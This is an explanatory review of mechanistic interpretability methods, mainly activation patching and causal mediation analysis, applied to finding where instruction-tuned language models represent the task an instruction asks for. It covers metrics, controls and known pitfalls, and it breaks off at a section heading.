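# Locating instruction representations in instruction-tuned language models with causal mediation analysis

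## What does it mean to find an instruction inside a language model?

An instruction-tuned language model is a neural network that predicts text and that its developers have trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language. Given the line "Map a country to its capital city" and then the word "Egypt", such a model produces "Cairo". Given a different instruction and the same country, it produces something else, so its internal states must differ according to the task at some stage of the computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, look for those states. They mostly use activation patching, which means copying a state from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. They want to find an instruction representation, which is an internal state that encodes which task the user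 asked for, rather than the task's input or result.

Researchers usually apply a causal standard, counting a state as an instruction representation only if changing it changes the answer in the way that a different instruction would. Decoding the task from the state is not enough, because a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, can often recover information that the model doesn't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes recovered the truth with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, yet several models' answers did not reflect it. Similar caution applies to instructions. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, trained a probe that distinguished the instructions for different tasks with over 98% accuracy, even in models without instruction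 tuning.

### One prompt, step by step

The Egypt prompt comes from *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025). The full prompt is "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:". The opening phrase is the instruction, and "Egypt" is the query.

The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model family that several of the studies use, the list has 4,096 entries, according to the developers' report by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running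 total at each position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Every step is an addition, so h(ℓ) equals the initial vector plus everything the layers up to ℓ have added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single part contributed.

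Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads, 32 per layer in the 7B model, move information between positions. A head at the final token "A:" assigns a weight to each position it can see, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at "A:". It might bring over information about "capital" or "Egypt". The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its 11,008 neurons computes a number from the current state and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads route information and MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts, such as which city belongs to which country. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Cairo" should score highest.

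### Which positions can read which

The models in these studies use causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the Egypt prompt, "Egypt" comes after the colon that follows "city", so the state at that colon may carry information about the task but not about this particular query. The final position can draw on the whole prompt.

Depth also limits what an attention head can read. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a head in layer 3 can read earlier tokens' streams only as they are at that layer. If the model computes something about the instruction at layer 20, heads in layer 10 cannot use it.

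The order of a prompt therefore affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, hardly better than with no passage at all. The final token could attend to the passage in either order, but when the passage came last, the options had already been processed without it, and later tokens cannot update earlier states. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap.

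The order of the instruction and the content matters when comparing studies of instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues put the instruction before the query, so the states at the instruction tokens contain no information about the query. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) puts the content first, for instance a short record with a fruit and a metal, and then names the field to report. The model has already processed the record when it reaches the instruction, so a state at an instruction token may already contain part of the answer.

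### How a model comes to follow instructions

A base model is a network that has learned, through pretraining, to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Pretraining for OLMo 2 7B used about 4 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue a text fluently, but pretraining doesn't specifically teach it to carry out requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next and trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred kind more likely than the rejected kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and showed that it works without reinforcement learning. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B with 939,104 prompts for SFT and about 367,000 for DPO, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On IFEval, a benchmark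 of instruction following, the model scored 66.9 after SFT, 73.0 after DPO and 72.3 after reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the same order of stages for the main versions of the successor family, Olmo 3.

OLMo is useful to researchers because its developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. The copies share an architecture and differ only in their weights, so comparing them can show what each stage changed. Laubrock discusses an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches the model how to respond. If this is right, the base model should already contain much of the mechanism for handling the Egypt prompt, and instruction tuning should mostly affect how an instruction activates it.

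### Task, query, answer and readiness

Suppose a researcher copies one state from the final position of the Egypt run into another run, and the output changes. The change alone doesn't show that the state held the instruction, because a state can carry at least four things that affect the output: the task (country to capital), the query (Egypt), the answer (Cairo), and a general tendency to treat the prompt as containing an instruction. Davidson and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they define a task representation as information that induces the correct mapping for a task "rather than the answer itself".

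A thought experiment separates most of these. A model is prompted for the capital of Japan in a source run and the currency of Egypt in a target run, and a state is copied from the first run into the second. If the model then outputs "Cairo", the state carried the task but not the query. If it outputs "yen", the state carried the query. "Tokyo" is ambiguous, since the state may have held the finished answer or both the task and the query. If the model still outputs "pound", the state carried none of these in a form that the rest of the network could use at that point. Many experiments change only the instruction and hold the query fixed. That is cleaner in other respects, but the task and the answer then change together, so a copied answer can look like a copied task.

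The line between task and query is sometimes a matter of judgement. In one of Pola and Balasubramanian's datasets, the rule "return exactly the value for the requested field" stays the same and only the field name changes. They call the field name the instruction, but it could also be called an argument to an instruction that never varies. Their letter-selection task, in which "first" becomes "last", changes the operation more clearly.

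Measuring readiness requires a different comparison, because both runs in the thought experiment contain an instruction. Davidson and colleagues compared real instructions with three kinds of uninformative text: token sequences sampled from the model, passages of ordinary prose, and instructions for unrelated tasks. An unrelated instruction still signals that there is some task to do, so it differs from the real instruction mainly in the specific task. Ordinary prose also differs from the real instruction in what Davidson and colleagues call "task-ness". A study that compares prompts with and without an instruction will pick up both differences.

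Models can also identify a task correctly but get the answer wrong. A model that answers "Nairobi" when asked for the capital of Egypt has evidently identified the task as naming a capital. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured this with what they call instructional accuracy, the share of answers that are the right type for the instruction, whether or not they are correct. It was above 50% for most of their models and tasks. It makes sense to check this before looking for a representation of the task, since a model that doesn't identify the task at all may not have one.

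### The senses of "where"

The "part" of a model that an instruction is in can be a token position (such as the colon at the end of the instruction), a layer, or a component (a particular head or neuron). It can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of the entries of a state, or the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every prompt.

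These differ greatly in number. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 352,000 MLP neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the options, describes the resulting trade-off. There are few enough layers to test them all, but each does so many things that a positive result explains little. Single neurons are more specific, although many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and a concept may be spread across a large number of them. A direction can capture such a concept, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding a good one usually requires labelled data or extra training.

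Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that it need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. The same is true of the instruction direction that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute in *Weight Patching* by averaging the difference between states with and without an instruction. This direction may well move the model towards following the instruction without capturing everything the model represents about it.

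Sun and colleagues focus mainly on the difference between states and weights. For example, neurons in an early layer might write the task into the residual stream, and a head in a middle layer might gather it. Copying that head's output into another run could transfer the task very effectively, even if instruction tuning had barely changed the head's weights. The head helps carry out the task when the model runs, but the learned ability is largely in the earlier neurons. A search over states and a search over weights can therefore correctly identify different parts of the same model.

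For the same reason, the word "localized" means little until one says which places are few. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied states from a single position, the last token of the instruction, into a run that contained only the query. For the question of whether an animal can fly, in a model with 16 layers, copying the states from layers 3 and 7 together raised the correct answer much further in the model's ranking of next tokens than copying either one alone. In terms of positions this is concentrated, since one token supplies enough to help. In terms of layers it is spread out. (They searched at that one position, so other positions may carry the task as well.)

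### What would count as a module

Locating instruction representations in a model does not by itself show that the model has a module for instructions. "Module" has no settled definition, as *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) notes, even though researchers widely regard modularity as important. Part of the difficulty is that structurally separate parts, such as a transformer's layers and heads, need not have separate functions. In the networks of that study, only extreme separation in the wiring led to separation in function.

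For instruction following, a modular structure can reasonably mean that three conditions hold, each of which an experiment can test.

- **Distinct function.** The part does an identifiable job that the rest of the network does not do. If it takes up the task, then disabling it should leave the model still treating Egypt as a country but no longer able to tell whether to give the capital or the currency.
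- **Limited effect on other parts.** Changing the part leaves other abilities more or less as they were. A drop in instruction following is weak evidence if the model also loses its grammar.
- **Reuse across tasks.** The same part does the same job when the instruction asks for a capital, an antonym or the colour of an animal.

Neuroscientists' standard test for whether two functions are separate is the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, switching off selected neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, meaning no separation. Searching for separable sets of directions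 and switching those off instead raised the score to 0.37, or 0.47 with a looser search method. A network can therefore have modules at the level of directions even when the test finds none at the level of neurons, because two tasks may depend on different directions while every neuron takes part in both.

Reuse is a separate condition, and arguably a harder one to meet. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for subsets of weights that implement particular functions and found that many typical networks use different weights for very different functions, but don't reuse the same weights when the same function recurs. A language model could likewise have separate circuits for capitals and antonyms, each removable without much damage elsewhere, but no shared part that handles instructions in general.

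## How does causal mediation analysis measure the effect of an internal state?

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In the usual example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator. When researchers apply the method to a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the mediator is an internal state, and the outcome is a score for the model's answer.

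### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x* be the reference value of the treatment (no drug) and x the new value (drug). Y_x is the outcome under x, and Z_x is the value the mediator takes under x. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives these definitions, where E is the average over a population:

Total effect = E[Y_x] − E[Y_x*]

Natural direct effect = E[Y_(x, Z_x*)] − E[Y_x*]

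Natural indirect effect = E[Y_(x*, Z_x)] − E[Y_x*]

For the direct effect, everyone gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, nobody gets the drug, but everyone takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. "Natural" distinguishes these from a controlled effect, where the experimenter sets everyone's aspirin to one chosen level. Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

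In general, the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Suppose everyone who gets the drug takes aspirin and nobody else does. Suppose also 10% of patients recover with neither, 20% with the drug alone, 15% with aspirin alone and 60% with both. The total effect is 50 percentage points, the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is 5. The other 35 points come from the interaction between the drug and aspirin, because the drug works much better with aspirin than without it.

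Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. Withdrawing the drug while patients keep taking aspirin lowers recovery from 60% to 15%, a direct effect of −45 percentage points. The indirect effect is 5 points, so the total effect is 5 − (−45) = 50 points. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

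One can also measure aspirin's contribution by taking it away from treated patients. Recovery then falls from 60% to 20%. This 40-point drop, which Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect, is eight times the natural indirect effect. Both numbers are valid, but they measure different effects, and the same choice comes up in language models.

Similarly, the effects of several mediators may not add up to the total effect. If either of two mediators is enough to produce an outcome, each has the full effect when tested alone, and the sum is twice the true total. If the outcome needs both, each has no effect alone, and the sum is zero. When mediators form a chain, as the residual stream does from one layer to the next, adding their effects counts the same influence repeatedly.

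### From patients to language models

Natural effects are hard to estimate in medicine because they require knowing how the same patient would respond both with and without the drug. With a trained language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by running the model on both prompts and recording everything. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of language models.

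They measured the outcome as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 93 here. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it would have for "man".

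The effects of attention heads were nearly additive. The sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of changing them all at once by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. The effects of neurons were far from additive. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically, but some of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.04, their separate effects would sum to 4 and their joint effect would be about 50, even though their effects are additive on a logarithmic scale.

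*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to factual recall rather than bias, in a version called causal tracing. Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" hides the subject. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

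Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject and layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states a rather different view. Meng and colleagues left out direct effects because they found them noisy and uninformative. The instruction studies also report only indirect effects, so they don't show how much of an instruction's influence bypasses the patched state. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect gives that amount only if the instruction and the patched state don't interact.

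The work closest to instructions is on arithmetic. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, copied the outputs of MLPs and attention layers between paired questions, for instance one that asks for the sum of 11 and 7 and one that asks for their product. The numbers stay the same and the operation changes, much as an instruction would change it. Effects were large in early MLPs at the operator word and then in attention layers and later MLPs at the final token. Where r is the answer to the source question, r′ the answer to the target question, and P and P* are probabilities before and after the patch, they computed:

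Indirect effect = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

Because both terms are relative changes, a rise in r from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a fall in r′ from 50% to 5%.

Stolfo and colleagues also added a control for copied answers. They compared ordinary pairs of questions with pairs that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the MLPs in the later half of the network at the final token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) for ordinary pairs, but only 4.4% when the result stayed the same. These MLPs therefore seem to process the result. Attention layers had a similar profile in both conditions, which suggests that they carry the numbers in the question. Without the control, a reader could easily have concluded that the model represents the question in the late MLPs.

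### The patching procedure

Researchers now usually call this procedure activation patching, although some papers use "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" or simply "causal mediation analysis" for the same thing. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its internal states.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and record the output.
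3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the stored one. Let the model compute everything downstream as usual.
4. Score how far the output has moved from the target run's answer towards the source run's answer.

The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions, and averages the results over many pairs of prompts. In Pearl's notation, the source prompt is x, the target prompt is x* and the state is Z. Step 3 produces Y_(x*, Z_x), and subtracting the result of step 2 from it gives the natural indirect effect.

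The size of the overwritten part affects what a result means. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so a patch at layer 20 replaces the contributions of all earlier layers at that position. Patching the output of one attention head replaces only that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. They also describe path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen downstream component. This can show whether a head influences the answer directly or through another head.

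### An instruction example

In one example, the source prompt is "Map a country to its capital: Q: Egypt A:" and the target prompt is "Map a country to its currency: Q: Egypt A:". A researcher saves the residual stream after layer 10 at the colon following "capital" and uses it to replace the state at the colon following "currency". Later layers can still read the states at the word "currency", which remains in the target prompt.

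The model's logits are its raw scores for each possible next token. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The logits below are invented, and the vocabulary has only four tokens to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Source run | Target run | Patched run | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
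| Logit of "Cairo" | 8 | 2 | 5 | |
| Logit of "Giza" | 5 | 3 | 3 | |
| Logit of "pound" | 3 | 7 | 6 | |
| Logit of "dinar" | 1 | 5 | 4 | |
| Probability of "Cairo" | 94.6% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 25% |
| Logit difference, "Cairo" minus "pound" | 5 | −5 | −1 | 40% |
| Reciprocal rank of "Cairo" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Top answer | Cairo | pound | pound | 0% |

The last column is the change from the target run to the patched run, divided by the change from the target run to the source run. For the logit difference, this is (−1 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.4. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this normalized logit difference. The same patch therefore produces 40%, 33%, 25% or none of the change from the target run to the source run, depending on the metric.

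### How to score the output

Probability depends exponentially on logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring effects in probability therefore exaggerates the importance of whichever layer pushes the answer past its competitors. It can also hide components that make the answer less likely, as Zhang and Nanda observed. In the example, "Cairo" starts at 0.6% in the target run, so a patch that made it less likely would barely change its probability.

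The logit difference doesn't have these problems. It stays the same when both answers' logits rise equally, which helps in finding the specific task but means it can't detect a general readiness to answer that raises "Cairo" and "pound" alike. It can also produce false positives. If a patch wrecked the computation and left all four logits equal, the logit difference would be 0, halfway between −5 and 5, and the patch would score 50%, more than the informative patch in the table. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

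Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on reciprocal rank because a state with large entries can raise the logits of all tokens together, which increases the answer's raw logit without making the answer more likely. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses reciprocal rank to check that a patch raises the new answer as well as lowering the old one. But reciprocal rank is much less sensitive to changes far down the ranking. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5, while moving from 1,000th to 100th adds only 0.009, so a patch can greatly improve an answer's rank while barely changing the score.

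Flip rate is the share of items for which the top answer after patching is the source run's answer. Pola and Balasubramanian use it. It is easy to interpret because a flip means the model answers the other question, but it does not measure partial effects. The patch in the table counts as a failure, but it would have counted as a complete success if it had raised "Cairo" to 6.1 instead of 5. If the instruction is spread over several states and none is enough to change the answer alone, the flip rate could be zero for each of them.

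Some outputs limit which metrics can be used. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies patching to failures on instructions that constrain a whole response, and lets the model write up to 4,096 tokens after each patch. No single pair of next tokens represents success for these instructions, so the score is the share of failures that a patch repairs. For short answers, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, and when the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

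### Restoring a signal or removing one

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying a state from a run that has the right information into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state is necessary, by checking whether the behaviour breaks. In the aspirin example, the first direction gave 5 points and the second gave 40.

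Suppose the model can read the task either from the colon or from the word "capital" itself. Restoring the colon's state is then enough to bring back "Cairo", but removing it does nothing, because the word is still there. Now suppose the model needs two states together, perhaps at different layers. Restoring one has no effect, but removing either breaks the answer. A study that only restores states one at a time will miss this second arrangement, and a study that only removes them will miss the first. (Whether layers carry an instruction jointly is a question for a later section.)

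"Sufficient" always means sufficient given everything else in the target run. The colon's state can produce "Cairo" only in combination with the query "Egypt", the "A:" that prompts an answer, and the model's weights.

When the two runs contain different instructions, a patch both removes part of the currency instruction and supplies part of the capital instruction. If the answer doesn't change, the copied state may still encode the capital task, but too weakly to override what remains of the currency instruction.

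### What the target run contains

Patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues copy the state into a filler token before the query, in a target run that contains no instruction. The model has no access to the original words, and no other instruction competes with the copied state, so a positive result is good evidence that a single position supplies useful information. That information could be the specific task, just the fact that there is a task, or the expected form of the answer. For example, "yes" might rise in rank partly because the copied state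 indicates that the answer should be yes or no.

Pola and Balasubramanian's target run uses a different instruction with the same number of tokens, such as "last" in place of "first" when the model must pick a letter from "moonlight". Both runs contain an instruction and ask for one word, so the patch isolates the choice between tasks. It can't detect the parts of instruction following that both tasks share, so a component that recognizes instructions in general could be essential and still show no effect.

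Unrelated text is a third option, and the kind of text determines how much of the general readiness remains (a later section compares the three kinds Davidson and colleagues used). Random noise, as in causal tracing, is riskier. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment with another subject in place of noise, such as "The Colosseum" instead of "The Eiffel Tower". The peak effect of the MLPs was two to five times higher with noise, although for some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never normally reach, and they recommend replacing tokens instead.

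None of these choices stops the task and the answer from changing together, but other prompt pairs can. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences that follow either an ABA or an ABB rule, and arranged the tokens so that both prompts have the same correct continuation. For instance, "sun moon" under ABA and "moon sun" under ABB both continue with "sun". If a patch carries the ABB rule into the first prompt, the model should answer "moon". Neither unpatched run would produce that answer, so the patch can't have simply copied it from the other run.

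With these pairs, they found effects in early and middle layers. When they kept the rule fixed and swapped the tokens, the effects appeared in later layers. The location therefore depended on the contrast, even with the same model and the same kind of patch. In a similar test in *Latent Concept Disentanglement*, copying a state from a prompt about Canada's calling code into a prompt that asks for capitals made Gemma-2-27B favour "Ottawa". The state evidently carried the country, while the target prompt supplied the request for a capital.

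Patching can itself disturb the model, so researchers also need a control patch. Pola and Balasubramanian copied states at tokens in the content, such as the word "moonlight", and found a flip rate of zero at every layer. This control is weak because their prompts put the content before the instruction, so the states at those tokens are the same in both runs and copying them changes nothing.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how models handle syntax, uses a better control. It patches in states from a run with the correct information and, separately, from a run with the wrong information, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. Both kinds of patch disturb the model, so the difference mostly reflects the content of the state. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, the difference was as low as −0.42 at two layers for one type of sentence. The correct state therefore repaired fewer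 answers than the wrong one, which a raw success rate would not have shown.

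## When does a patching result fail to show where information is stored?

A patch can change the answer through a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary runs, or leave the answer unchanged even though the patched part matters. Even without either error, a large effect from patching layer 10, for example, shows only that the state there can influence the answer. The weights that produced the information may be in earlier layers, and layer 10 may be a poor place to edit the model.

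### States that the model never produces

A patch combines activations from two runs, and the result may be unlike anything the model computes by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for patches that copy individual coordinates. Suppose a model's states for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. A patch takes the first coordinate from a source state at (1, 0) and the second from a target state at (0, 1). The patched state is (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. With enough patches, some patched states will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

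Grant and colleagues then examined three methods that researchers use on real networks, including adding the average difference between two sets of states. With all three, the patched states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed among themselves. This difference is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but harmful if it triggers a computation that ordinary runs never use, especially because that computation may produce the answer the researcher predicted.

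Copying a whole residual-stream vector is safer because that vector occurred in some run, but the context it is copied into can still be unnatural for it. For instance, Bigoulaeva and colleagues copy an instruction's state into a filler token in a prompt without an instruction, a combination that no ordinary prompt would produce.

Measuring how unusual each patched state is can help guard against misleading results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between entries. By default it flags distances above 2, which seems too strict for large states. If the states follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, the typical distance is about √d, or 64 for a vector with 4,096 entries, so the library would flag nearly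 every natural state as well. A threshold based on the distances found in ordinary runs would be more informative. Grant and colleagues instead penalize unusual states while learning which subspace to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the patched states more natural without lowering accuracy, though they call it only an initial step.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Instead of a whole state, a researcher can copy only its component along one direction v, a vector of length 1:

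patched state = target state + (p_source − p_target) v

Here p is the projection of each state onto v. A common way to find v is distributed alignment search, which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can find a direction that changes the answer as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction.

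Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value never affects the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. With a source input of 5 and a target input of 1, the hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching the target run along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches the source input, although the patch left the third value unchanged. This happens because patching along that direction converts part of the difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which never varies in ordinary runs.

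Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Patching along the direction they learned in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. When they removed the direction's null-space part, which the MLP's output weights cancel, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire hidden state increased the logit difference by 8%, meaning the model became slightly more confident in its original answer.

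A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, where anything over 100% means that the model came to prefer the other name on average. The reductions in the two checks were 127.5% and 123.6%. No signal at that position can bypass a patch to the residual stream, whereas signals can bypass a patch to an MLP's hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, at least three-quarters of the hidden state's dimensions also have no effect on the MLP's output.

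Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed distributed alignment search, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They also object that Makelov et al.'s factual recall experiments trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the directions could have memorized an answer. This second objection seems right, but the first depends on the metric. GPT-2 Small favours the correct name by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in that logit difference still leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, so the answer rarely changes, but the effect is substantial for one component.

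Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space check would reject directions that the model does use. In the copying network, they apply it to the third value and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But rescaling the remaining part of the direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives a patched state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the check does not distinguish the two directions in such a small network. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, particularly the failure of the full MLP patch, which copies the learned direction along with everything else.

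### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search is one form of a wider approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "identify the task, then apply it to the query", and looks for a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. If changing a mapped state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

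*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Two of the assumptions help explain why. The first is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so each state identifies its input and a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. The second is that, for every possible output, some hidden state makes the later layers produce it, so the map can find a state that gives whichever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

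Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The maps also fitted the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training.

Restricting maps to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. A practical control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and see how well it does. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of a successful map may be informative. Copying a whole state avoids the problem because it involves no learned map, but it cannot isolate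 the task from everything else in the state.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing part of a model may have little effect because other parts make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output from other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The first is its direct effect, which is what its own output contributes to the top answer's logit. The second is the total change in that logit after all later layers have responded to the replacement.

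For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because breaking one layer could also disrupt later ones. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, also pushed it down less once the attention layer had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would appear to add only about 0.6.

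Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, was an earlier explanation for such backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because they found the behaviour in a model trained without dropout. Whatever the cause, a small effect from removing a layer is weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. It helps to measure direct effects as well, and to remove several parts together. Patches that restore information may also show too small an effect if late MLPs partly cancel the restored answer.

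Testing one part at a time can also miss information that is spread across several parts. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues learned a direction for the order of the names separately in each attention head of layer 8. Interchange accuracy was 0% for every head but about 48% for the heads' combined output.

### Results that depend on the method

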